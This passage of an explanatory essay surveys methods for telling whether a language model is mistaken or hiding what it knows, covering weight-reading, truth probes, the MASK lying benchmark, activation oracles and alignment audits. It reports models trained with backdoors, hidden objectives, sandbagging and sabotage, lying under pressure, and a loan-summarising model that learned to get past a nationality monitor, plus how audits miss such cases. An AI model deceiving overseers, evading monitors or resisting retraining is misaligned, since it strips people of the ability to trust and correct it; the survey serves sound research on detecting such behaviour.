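Ahmed concludes that Opus does accurate arithmetic near a network's input and output and takes the meanings from datasets it remembers. The evidence is thin, since Ahmed ran most conditions only once and didn't test Astra, and anyone would struggle to trace 125,000 weights without a calculator. But taking meanings from memory would be a serious error in the Geneva case. Most language models have learned that Bern is the Swiss capital, so an AI that fills gaps with what is usual might report the same of a model that had learned something else. It would be least reliable on unusual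 models, which we most need to check.

### What happens with language models?

Goworek and colleagues also gave Astra the weights of two language models with 190 million weights each. Astra could search the weight files but not run code on them. The team had poisoned one model to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. When they poisoned it throughout training, Astra identified the poisoned model in all 10 runs. When they poisoned it only at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, and random guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time.

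In a harder test, Astra had to pick which of two adapters was malicious. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. One malicious adapter made the model always lie, and another made it run a scam. Astra chose correctly in 23 of 32 cases, a score that guessing would reach only about 1% of the time. But it never worked out what the malicious adapters did, and it never found the keyword in the poisoned models.

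Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested such abilities more systematically, with 42 tasks on networks of 2,000 to 7 billion weights. The AI agents can analyse weights with Python, but a monitor limits how often they run a network and looks for attempts to train it. The score for each task is

$$S = G \cdot e^{-2.23D}\,(1 - 0.1u)\,(1 - 0.1c)$$

Here $G$ is how much of the task the agent achieved, $D$ is the damage to the network's other abilities, and $u$ and $c$ are the shares of the editing and computing budgets it used. An edit that achieves 60% of the possible improvement but lowers performance on other tests by 10% would score 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, before the two small deductions.

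| Kind of task | Tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 10 | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Repairing networks | 13 | 0.404 | 0.571 (9 tasks) |
| Recognising impossible edits | 5 | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Writing networks from scratch | 6 | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Compressing networks without data | 8 | 0.207 | 0.220 |

Opus 5.5 averages 0.535 across the five kinds. On the 38 tasks that both models attempted, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.568 and Opus scored 0.546. These scores are lower bounds because suspicious runs count as zero until a person reviews them, and no one had reviewed them yet. The agents were good with small networks, but none came close to repairing a language model as well as gradient descent can.

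The impossible edits are the closest these studies come to the Geneva question. An agent has to decide whether a model has a blocked skill that an edit could release, or never had the skill. A model that pretends not to know Switzerland's capital is like the first case, and a model that doesn't know it is like the second. The three Claude models tested scored between 0.485 and 0.500 on every one of these tasks, about what random guessing would give. There were only five tasks, and the weights alone may not contain enough information to decide, but current models evidently can't make this distinction reliably by inspecting weights.

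### Why are machine-written networks easier to read?

AI systems can also write networks from scratch, and they read these networks much better than trained ones. In the original experiments, Astra wrote a 20,486-weight Breakout player in a single reply. The player scored 517, while a network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning. Goworek and colleagues suspect that this training was poorly tuned. In their own three attempts, Astra's players scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra did just as well on mirror-image and upside-down versions of the game that exist nowhere else, so it wasn't recalling a network from its training data.

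Astra's original network has only 815 nonzero weights. Two neurons in the first layer track which way the ball is moving, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. Astra and Opus 5.5 separately translated the network back into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions the team tested. The programs also showed that the network does not use the bricks to choose its moves.

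Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, found the same style in networks that language models wrote for 20 unpublished games. When the models could choose the design, 93% of the weights were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small integers or powers of two. Lehmann calls these networks "programs in network form". In all 70 cases where a network written in one attempt solved at least half of the test episodes, a Python program by the same model did too. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model first works out a program and then translates it into weights.

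Such weights are easy to read because each one has a specific function. Suppose a neuron has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, with weights of 1 and 1 and a constant of −1, followed by ReLU. It outputs 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, so it computes "and". A trained neuron might do roughly the same with weights of 0.83 and 1.07 and a constant of −0.91, plus 498 small weights to other inputs. To be sure that it computes "and", someone would have to show that those other inputs never combine to change the output much. Gradient descent doesn't generally produce zeros or whole numbers. It adjusts every weight that affects the loss, and the computation ends up spread over many of them.

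Written networks also behave differently from trained ones. Lehmann added random noise, one ten-millionth the typical size of the weights, to 18 written networks, and their success rate fell from 51% to 31%. Few of the tasks that people train networks for have a short program to compile. When Astra wrote networks to recognise handwritten digits, they were right about 50% of the time. A trained network of the same design gets 97%, and comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82%. So the perfect translations of written networks are weak evidence that AI systems can read trained ones.

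### To whom would the model be transparent?

On Humphreys's definition, opacity is relative to an observer, so the same weights could be transparent to an AI system and opaque to us. We would then have one model's report about another, and we can't read the weights of either. Appel and Haken knew what procedure the computer followed in their proof, but we don't know what procedure Astra follows when it reads weights. Ahmed's results also show that a model's explanation can combine a correct measurement with a guess.

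We could still check some reports without trusting their author. Anyone can run a network and its Python translation on the same positions and compare the moves. Researchers can also test an explanation by changing the network and seeing what happens. Lehmann took five written networks, removed parts that the writers had described, and confirmed 14 of 17 predictions about the effects. In one case, removing what the writer called a flood fill (a way to find every square reachable from a starting point) cut success from 97% to zero.

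These checks work best when Astra reports that something is present. If it reports that two particular neurons make a model answer "Geneva", researchers can switch them off and see whether the answer changes. A report that the model is hiding nothing gives them nothing to switch off, so they would have to rely on how often Astra had found problems that people planted in other models, and so far it has usually failed to identify them. Even a good record on planted problems might not carry over to problems that arise on their own.

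Asking several AI readers is of limited help. In all 10 runs on the model poisoned throughout training, Astra identified the same few rare tokens as the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish. Systems with similar training could easily share such mistakes, and a capable one might deliberately leave something out.

Identifying a small network's task also falls far short of stating a large model's beliefs. We know that GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word, but we can't tell from this which city it takes to be the Swiss capital. Large models also have too many weights to read in full. If each weight takes four tokens to write out, a game network fills about 69,000 tokens and GPT-3 would fill 700 billion. A reader would have to use tools and choose which parts to examine, as human researchers do. Neel Nanda, whom Goworek and colleagues cite, sees the MIT results as a sign that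 Astra is surprisingly good at "old school" interpretability research. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, thinks Astra probably learned to do this from people's earlier experiments.

If so, AI readers could greatly speed up interpretability while using methods that people can follow and check. But they would have the same gaps as those methods. We can check Astra's answer that a network plays Breakout because somebody knows which game the network trained on. To check an answer that a model believes Bern is the capital and is hiding that belief, we would need some other test of what the model believes.

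## How could one tell what a model believes?

To design such a test, we first have to decide what a belief in a neural network would be. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) borrows the idea of propositional attitudes, which philosophers use to describe people. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "it is hot outside". A person can believe this proposition, want it to be true, or suppose it for the sake of argument, and these attitudes lead to different behaviour.

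Chalmers argues that to know what a system believes, one must know which propositions it represents and what attitude it takes to them, as well as which concepts are active. If "kill" and "humans" are both active in a network, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or might be trying to cause one. As a long-term goal, Chalmers proposes thought logging, which means keeping a running record of an AI system's most relevant attitudes. In the Geneva case, an ideal log might contain the entry "judges that Bern is the capital, intends to answer Geneva".

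Chalmers also distinguishes beliefs from judgments. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, but they make that judgment only when they think about it. In a network, the beliefs would be in the weights and the judgments in the activations. The LessWrong commenter asked whether we could tell what GPT-3 believes by looking at its weights. But the methods in this section mostly examine activations or answers, which requires running the model on a relevant question first.

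### Could a language model have beliefs at all?

A network trained to predict text might do so better if it keeps track of which claims are true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) makes this point against researchers who think it makes no sense to ask what a model believes. The paper quotes Murray Shanahan's argument that a basic language model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction", and replies that this confuses a system's goal with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and the ability to track the truth about some things came about as a by-product.

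This is a good answer to Shanahan's argument, but it only shows that a model could have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have nothing that plays the role of a belief, in which case they think saying that models believe things would not be very useful.

Chalmers avoids some of the dispute by widening the category. A thermostat has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but it represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims for 70. He counts such states as generalized propositional attitudes, which researchers can look for without first deciding whether a system has a mind. That is enough for the Geneva question. We want to know whether the model carries the right answer and uses it, whatever we call that state. (The belief states of computational mechanics are something else, since they mainly concern which source a text comes from.)

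### What should a belief do?

Economists can find out how likely a person thinks an event is by paying for forecasts. One scheme pays $1 - (1-x)^2$ dollars if the event happens and $1 - x^2$ if it doesn't, where $x$ is the probability the person announced. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely expects to earn 79 cents by saying so, but only 70 cents by claiming to be certain of rain. Nobody can pay a language model, and the promise of money might not affect its answers. But researchers can read and change any of its activations, and restart it with no memory of earlier questions.

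Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking inside the model for a mark that distinguishes true claims from false ones. They set four requirements, which a mark can meet to different degrees.

Accuracy means that the marks are mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. Otherwise the marks couldn't help explain why the model performs so well. But researchers can check this only on settled facts, which excludes many questions people want to ask a model, such as whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct.

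Coherence means that the probabilities a model assigns to related sentences are consistent. A model that gives "Bern is the capital" a probability of 90% should give "Bern is not the capital" about 10%, and rewording either sentence should barely change its probability.

Uniformity means that researchers can read the marks the same way on every topic. Without it, a method that works for claims about cities might fail for claims about medicine, so we could not rely on it where we don't already know the answers.

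The use requirement is that the model relies on the marks to produce its output. Suppose someone going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers reverse the mark on "umbrellas help keep people dry" and the model then recommends the newspaper, it probably uses that mark. This is the hardest requirement to test, because what a model does with a belief also depends on its aims, and a true belief can help it either inform people or deceive them.

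### How does a truth probe work?

A probe is a small classifier that sees a model's activations but not the text that produced them. To train a truth probe, researchers feed the model many statements they know to be true or false and record its activations, usually at the last word. The simplest kind, a linear probe, turns those activations $h$ into a probability:

$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

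Here $w$ is a list of numbers, one for each activation, and $b$ is a constant. The researchers adjust both until the probe's answers match the labels, without changing the model. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction, and true statements tend to lie further along it than false ones.

Suppose a model had only two activations, and training the probe gave $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$. If "Bern is the capital of Switzerland" produces the activations (1.5, 0.5), the weighted sum plus $b$ is 1.5 and the probe gives a probability of 82%. If "Geneva is the capital of Switzerland" produces (0.2, 1.1), the total is −1.7 and the probability is 15%.

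The researchers then test the probe on statements it hasn't seen. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported high accuracy on such tests, but their statements contained no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to 40–60%, even when they gave the probes some training on other negated sentences.

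A probe that ignored the word "not" would do about this badly. If it were correct on 80% of the positive sentences, it would be correct on only 20% of the negated ones, or 50% overall. Such a probe could be detecting that "Paris", "capital" and "France" often occur together, which is related to truth but isn't the same thing.

Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to do without labels in 2022. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of statements, one that answers yes and one that answers no. If the probe gives these the probabilities $p_+$ and $p_-$, training minimises

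$$(p_+ + p_- - 1)^2 + \min(p_+, p_-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite claims. The second term keeps the probe from assigning 50% to every claim. Since the method doesn't require anyone to know the right answers, researchers could in principle use it on questions that people can't answer.

But many properties other than truth also pass this test. For example, a probe could call the yes statement true whenever the question mentions an animal, and the no statement true otherwise. It would always give one statement a probability of 1 and the other 0, so it would get a perfect score whether or not its answers were correct. A probe that marks every truth as false and every falsehood as true would also get a perfect score. Herrmann and Levinstein give the more realistic example of a probe that detects what most Westerners believe. It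 would agree with a truth probe on nearly every question that researchers can check, but would mislead them on questions where the model disagrees with common opinion.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later tested whether a model uses a candidate truth direction, as well as how accurately the direction separates true statements from false ones. Changing activations along the direction made the model treat false statements as true and vice versa, which is better evidence than high accuracy alone. But the direction seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein call weak evidence against uniformity. If adding "not" can change the direction, we have little reason to trust a probe trained on geography to measure what a model believes about an unfamiliar topic. Researchers might still find a more complicated rule that works across topics,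 which Herrmann and Levinstein would also count as uniformity.

### What do models say under pressure?

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures lying from answers alone, so its test works on any model. It takes a model's belief to be the answer the model gives when nothing pressures it to lie, provided the model answers repeated and related questions consistently. The model lies if it states something different in a situation where the statement is meant to be accepted as true.

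One test of whether models lie uses 1,500 cases, each built around a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the truth, for instance by asking it to write a press statement for somebody who would prefer another answer. The model then answers three neutral questions about the proposition, plus two related ones if the proposition is a yes-or-no matter. Another language model identifies the claim in each reply, and a program compares the claims. If the neutral answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief about the proposition, so its reply to the first prompt can't count as a lie.

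The ten lying rates listed range from 26.6% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied, its answers matched their automated labels in 83.6% of the cases they compared. This suggests that most of the statements labeled as lies were not honest mistakes, although the labels agreed with human ones in only 86.4% of a sample of 150.

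Across 27 models, those trained with more compute were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The lower honesty may come partly from the scoring, because larger models give consistent neutral answers more often and so have more opportunities to count as lying.

Ren and colleagues also tried to make two Llama 2 models more honest by training small adapters to push their activations towards the pattern that honest prompts produce. The adapters raised the models' honesty scores by 6.6 and 13.1 percentage points. An instruction to be honest raised them by 12.2 and 8.8, so the two methods worked about equally well on average. The result suggests that this pattern influences honesty, but it doesn't show what either model believes.

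Scores have risen a lot since then. The top score on Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard of September 2025 was 96.13%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.33% in its reasoning mode. The top score on a later leaderboard, Scale Labs' *MASK*, is 96.28%. The forum post *Smarter Models Lie Less* argues from such results that more capable models lie less, though it grants that the correlation is not that strong and that other benchmarks would have to confirm it.

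These scores measure how often a model avoids lying, which is a lower standard than honesty. A model's evasive answers and cases where it has no belief both count in its favour, and Scale Labs reports that they make up about 25–35% of responses. A commenter on *The MASK Benchmark*, a forum post about the paper, proposed counting only the cases in which a model was either honest or lying. By that count, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was honest 63% of the time, and most other models were well below 50%. Newer models may also have an advantage because the prompts were designed to trip up seven models from 2024.

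MASK can detect when a model answers "Bern" to a neutral question and "Geneva" under pressure. But if a model always hides what it knows, it will answer "Geneva" to the neutral question too, and MASK will record it as honest and mistaken. The method assumes that a model states its beliefs when nobody gives it a reason to lie. That assumption is reasonable for most models today, but we would doubt it for a model that might be hiding something.

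### Would a liar be surprised?

jem-mosig suggested catching a liar by its lack of surprise when events contradict the lie. In a language model this is easy to measure, because the surprise at a word, $s$, is just the loss on that word. Suppose we show a model an almanac entry for Switzerland that stops just before the name of the capital. If the model gives "Bern" a probability of 1%, its surprise at that word is 4.6 nats. At 90%, it is only 0.1. A model that insists on "Geneva" in conversation but barely reacts to "Bern" in an almanac probably knows the answer.

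jem-mosig worried most about the step of making the system believe that the contradicting event has happened. This step is easier for the Geneva question than for a prediction about tomorrow, because the fact is already settled and we only have to show the model a document. But the model might take the document for fiction or part of a test. The document might also change the belief we want to measure, which is why Ren and colleagues avoid prompts that claim new evidence. We should therefore measure the surprise at the document's first mention of the capital, before the model can learn from it.

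We can partly separate surprise at the fact from surprise at the wording by comparing the two cities in many wordings $v$ and averaging the difference:

$$D = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{v} \big[\, s(\text{Geneva} \mid v) - s(\text{Bern} \mid v) \,\big]$$

where $m$ is the number of wordings. In the almanac, the surprise might be 4.0 nats for "Geneva" and 0.5 for "Bern". In an oddly phrased sentence, it might be 7.0 and 3.5. "Bern" is now almost as surprising as "Geneva" was in the almanac, but the difference is still 3.5. This assumes that odd wording makes both cities equally surprising, which won't be exactly true, although using many wordings helps. It also makes it harder for a clever system to prepare by forgetting that one particular wording was possible.

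A deeper problem is that we calculate surprise from the model's own output probabilities. A model that can pretend in its answers can pretend in those too, since it avoids saying "Bern" by giving "Bern" a low probability. So the test could catch a model that pretends not to know only in conversation, but a more careful model would pass. To catch the second, we would have to measure surprise inside the network, before it affects the output, and that requires knowing how the network represents what it expects. jem-mosig thought any solution would probably be specific to one architecture.

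### Reading the words a model could say

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic described a way to read some of these internal states as words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares them to the thoughts that people can describe and control, such as a plan to go shopping, as opposed to the unnoticed processing that adjusts our posture. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call their method the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate how a small change in the activations at one position would affect the final layer, there and later in the text, and average this over 1,000 prompts:

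$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying this matrix by the one that turns the model's final activations into words gives a direction $v$ for every word in its vocabulary. The score for a word is approximately $v \cdot h_\ell$. This has the same form as a linear probe, but the numbers come from the model itself, so nobody has to label statements as true or false. The averaging picks out words that the activations generally make the model more likely to output, even if it doesn't output them this time.

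When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps changed the answer as intended in 70% of 50 prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

They also tested whether one change affects several related answers. When they replaced "France" with "China", the model answered prompts about France's capital, language and continent with China's. This worked in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. The method worked best with countries.

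So the model does use these representations, but the swap changes which country it represents without changing its beliefs about that country. It presumably still takes Paris to be the capital of France. To change that belief, researchers would have to alter the link between the country and its capital. Kevin Meng and colleagues developed a way to edit such links in the weights. According to Ren and colleagues, Meng's team found that once a model has encoded a fact, it uses that fact consistently across prompts.

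The lens also misses most of what happens in a model. Its words account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, with about 25 of them active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's activations. The model then said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. By the requirement of use, the model seems to have one belief about the passage's language when it answers questions and another when it continues the text.

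Simple recall may also bypass the lens. When the researchers suppressed the lens's ten strongest words at each position, the model did almost as well as before on multiple-choice questions that mainly test factual knowledge, but much worse on questions that needed two steps. "What is the capital of Switzerland?" needs only one step, so the model could know the answer even if "Bern" doesn't appear in the lens.

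If "Bern" does appear, we learn only that the concept is active, as we would from a neuron that responds to "Bern". The word might appear because the model takes Bern to be the capital, because it is considering and rejecting that answer, or because it is thinking about Swiss cities. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens, but this doesn't show that the model believed anything about oranges. A word sometimes appears even when the model is told to ignore the thing it names, though less often than when the model is told to think about it.

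### Testing the Geneva case

None of these methods alone can distinguish a mistaken model from one that gives wrong answers on purpose, but researchers could combine them. They would first need two models for comparison, like those imagined earlier, one mistaken because of altered text and one trained to give wrong capitals on purpose.

The first step is to ask neutrally, in several wordings, and to include questions whose answers depend on the belief. For example, if a model has really absorbed the false belief that Geneva is the Swiss capital, its answers should describe a capital where most people speak French and can walk to a lake. In Bern, the actual capital, most people speak German and there is no lake.

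The researchers would then vary the model's reasons to pretend. Some prompts could say that models with good geography scores will be retrained, and others that the model with the best score will be released. If the model is mistaken rather than pretending, it has no better answer to switch to when the incentive changes.

Next, they would examine the activations while the model outputs "Geneva". They could apply a truth probe to the statements about both cities, and use the lens on a two-step question, such as the one about language, because answering it is more likely to require an explicit representation of the capital.

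Finally, they could replace "Bern" with "Geneva" in the model's activations at a layer before it has chosen its answer. If the model works out the right answer in order to avoid it, it should now avoid "Geneva" and name some other city. A mistaken model doesn't rely on "Bern" to answer, so the change should have little effect. The table shows what we would expect in each case, including for a model with no settled view.

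| Test | Mistaken | Playing dumb | No settled view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral and related questions | "Geneva", with French and a lake | "Bern" if it sees no reason to pretend, otherwise "Geneva" | Depends on the wording |
| Changing the reason to pretend | Still "Geneva" | May switch to "Bern" | May change, but without following the incentive |
| Truth probe during the answer | Marks "Geneva" as true | Marks "Bern" as true | No stable result |
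| Replacing "Bern" with "Geneva" inside the model | Little change | Names another city | Hard to predict |

If a model switches to "Bern" whenever the incentive changes, and the probe marks "Bern" as true while the model is saying "Geneva", the model is very likely pretending not to know the answer. The replacement test would strengthen this evidence by showing that the model uses the right answer to produce the wrong one.

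It is harder to establish that a model is mistaken, because most of the evidence is a failure to find signs that it knows the truth. The probe may find nothing because it doesn't work on this model. Replacing "Bern" may have no effect because the model has learned to say "Geneva" by rote, even though it knows the right answer. The model's answers to related questions are better evidence, but a capable model that was pretending could make those consistent with "Geneva" too, for example by saying that the capital is on a lake.

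As a further test, the researchers could train a copy of the model to answer correctly about the capitals of other countries, without mentioning Switzerland. If the copy then says "Bern", the model must already have had the information, because the new training didn't provide it. If the copy still says "Geneva", an honest mistake becomes more likely, although the training might only have taught it to be truthful about the other countries.

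A model with no settled view might only track which answer suits each kind of text. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements, we would then have no reason to say that it believes either answer, so it would be neither mistaken nor pretending not to know the right answer.

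## How could one tell what a model intends?

Suppose such tests show that a model takes Bern to be the Swiss capital even as it answers "Geneva". We would then know that it isn't mistaken, but not what it is trying to do. It might be pretending not to know so that nobody retrains it. It might have read the prompt as a story and be playing a confused tourist. Or training might have left it with a habit of giving wrong answers about capitals that serves no purpose.

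Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use a triangle of beliefs, desires and actions to explain the problem. If we know two of them, we can often work out the third. A dog that wants the food on a table and thinks nobody is watching will probably take it. We can mostly take an animal's desires for granted, because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover a good deal of what animals do. Nobody has a similar list for language models, so we usually have to infer their beliefs and desires together from the same behaviour. We can sometimes catch a person, and perhaps a coding agent, acting against their own words, but a model that only answers questions takes no separate actions that we could compare with what it says.

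### Plans, goals and habits

A model's intention may extend no further than the next line of verse. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes giving Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model began the second line, its activations already seemed to represent a plan to end that line with "rabbit". When the researchers pushed the activations towards a mouse instead, the model changed its rhyme to match about half the time, so it did have a plan for the line.

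A model with a stable goal keeps it across conversations and finds new ways to pursue it when circumstances change. A habit can look like a goal from the outside. An opossum fools predators by playing dead without any idea of what they think, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude.

It can be hard to tell which of these a model resembles. Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications, and another copy of the model decided on the loans. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned this, or it might have acquired a reflex to describe some people more harshly. Smith and colleagues would guess that it was a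 reflex, since the training was so narrow, but they say that finding out would take further investigation.

They suggest a test for a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. In the Geneva case, we could tell the model that we already have a record of it naming Bern. A model that says "Geneva" to look ignorant should then change its tactics, because the answer no longer fools anyone, while a model that says it out of habit should keep saying it. A single result would be weak evidence, since the model might not believe us about the record.

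A goal can also be conditional, so tests need to cover many situations. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models that give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behave normally with everyone else. If a behaviour appears at random in 1% of conversations, 300 conversations have about a 95% chance of showing it at least once. But conversations with other people would not reveal the biased feedback, however many were run.

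A goal may not be stored in any one place. A chess program that searches through possible moves might often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another. Its opponents could learn to expect them, even if nothing in the program represents the idea of a discovered attack. A model might similarly avoid being retrained because of many separate reactions, none of which represents retraining as something to avoid. Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system has a belief or a desire to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. On this view, an internal representation of a goal would be good evidence that a model has the goal, but researchers could fail to find one in a model that does.

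### An objective that researchers planted

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a model to see whether anyone could discover it. The objective was to do whatever the model believed would score highly with reward models, which score chatbots' answers. They first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

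The other five biases could help distinguish a goal from a collection of habits, because a goal of getting high scores would give the model a reason to act on biases it had only read about, and 47 separate habits would not.

Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Success depended heavily on access to the training data. When Anthropic researchers later gave the task to AI agents, the agents could succeed using a sparse autoencoder (a dictionary of features) trained on the same data as the model, but they failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the invented study. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the documents.

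Auditors without such access did worse in another 2025 exercise, which was closer to the Geneva case. They had to identify models that were deliberately underperforming, and questioning the models was not enough.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the hidden objective with a tool that puts activations into words. One copy of a language model, $V$, writes a description of a set of activations $h$, and another copy, $R$, tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training makes this error small:

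$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

The description has to contain whatever $R$ needs, so nobody has to supply the right answers. The trained pairs accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

With this tool, AI agents could find the model's objective without any training data. In a typical success, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and read in the descriptions of the model's activations that this was a known bias of reward models. The tool helped the agents connect a behaviour to the idea of reward model bias, a step an auditor needs to infer the model's goal from its behaviours. It did not help them find many more of the model's odd behaviours.

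But the test was easier than a real audit in two ways. First, the researchers worked at a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward model bias. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models, and someone looking for an unknown goal would not know which layer to choose. Second, the describing model began as a copy of the audited one, so it had already learned about the Oxford study. Making such a copy requires the weights, which a company auditing its own model has but an outsider may not.

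Agents with access only to the early training documents also did better than agents with access to all the training data. The agents with full access expected misbehaviour to come from the later stages of training, so they searched there and missed the study.

### Can we just ask the activations?

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made oracles from copies of the model under study. They inserted activations where words would normally go, then added a question in plain English. They trained the oracles on about a million examples of identifying a model's hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicting the words before or after the activations.

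One test used 20 models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that secretly follow coded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%. Methods that used only the models' outputs matched or beat the oracle on at least one of the three secret-keeping tests.

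*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in an evaluation or in deployment. It presented the two options in both orders, in case the oracle favoured whichever came last.

An oracle's answers are hard to trust because it tends to guess even when it has little evidence. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that asking the same question repeatedly helps identify which answers are reliable. On the secret words, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% of the answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases reached that level of agreement.

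An oracle can also give the right answer without using any information about the model's intentions. It might reconstruct the conversation from the activations and then answer as any reader would. If we asked whether our model was hiding something, the oracle could recover the question about Switzerland and the reply "Geneva", identify the reply as wrong, and answer yes on that basis alone.

### Which tools help an auditor?

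Sheshadri and colleagues compared such tools on 56 models. They trained each of 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's interests, into one model with documents that describe it and into another with conversations that demonstrate it. They then made two versions of each model, trained by different methods not to confess. An AI agent investigated every version 16 times with each tool. It submitted ten guesses per run, and one correct guess was enough.

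The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only talk to the model. The best tools did not look inside the model. One used another AI to write many fragments of text for the model to continue outside the usual chat format, which raised the success rate to 58%. Tools that use activations helped with the easiest group of models, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they made the agent slightly worse on models given the more effective training against confession.

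The tools sometimes produced good evidence that the agent then failed to use. For a model that cheats on programming tests, a dictionary of features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. In other cases, the agent made better use of the clues. It found one model's opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, but in 14 with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two of the text-only methods.

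These results are about hidden behaviours more than intentions. A model can become increasingly cheerful during a conversation without having a goal. Other models sound more as if they have goals, such as one that secretly aims to make users attached to it. But the agent only had to describe the behaviour to succeed, whether or not a goal caused it.

Human judgment still helped in a January 2026 test of a lighter version of Anthropic's own audit, reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign models. An AI agent tested each model in about 2,100 conversations, and a researcher had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly, which would happen about 3% of the time by flipping coins.

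The agent's reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always noted the sabotage, but the evidence was lost when the agent combined thousands of them, much as a rare lie barely changes an average loss. The researcher found the evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations himself. The saboteurs were also easier to catch than a careful schemer would be, since nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an earlier red-teaming agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

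### The shortage of confirmed cases

Researchers have also built probes for deception itself. These work like truth probes but are trained to distinguish deceptive responses from honest ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested theirs in 2025 on several scenarios, including one in which the model plays a trading bot that receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If the bot trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information.

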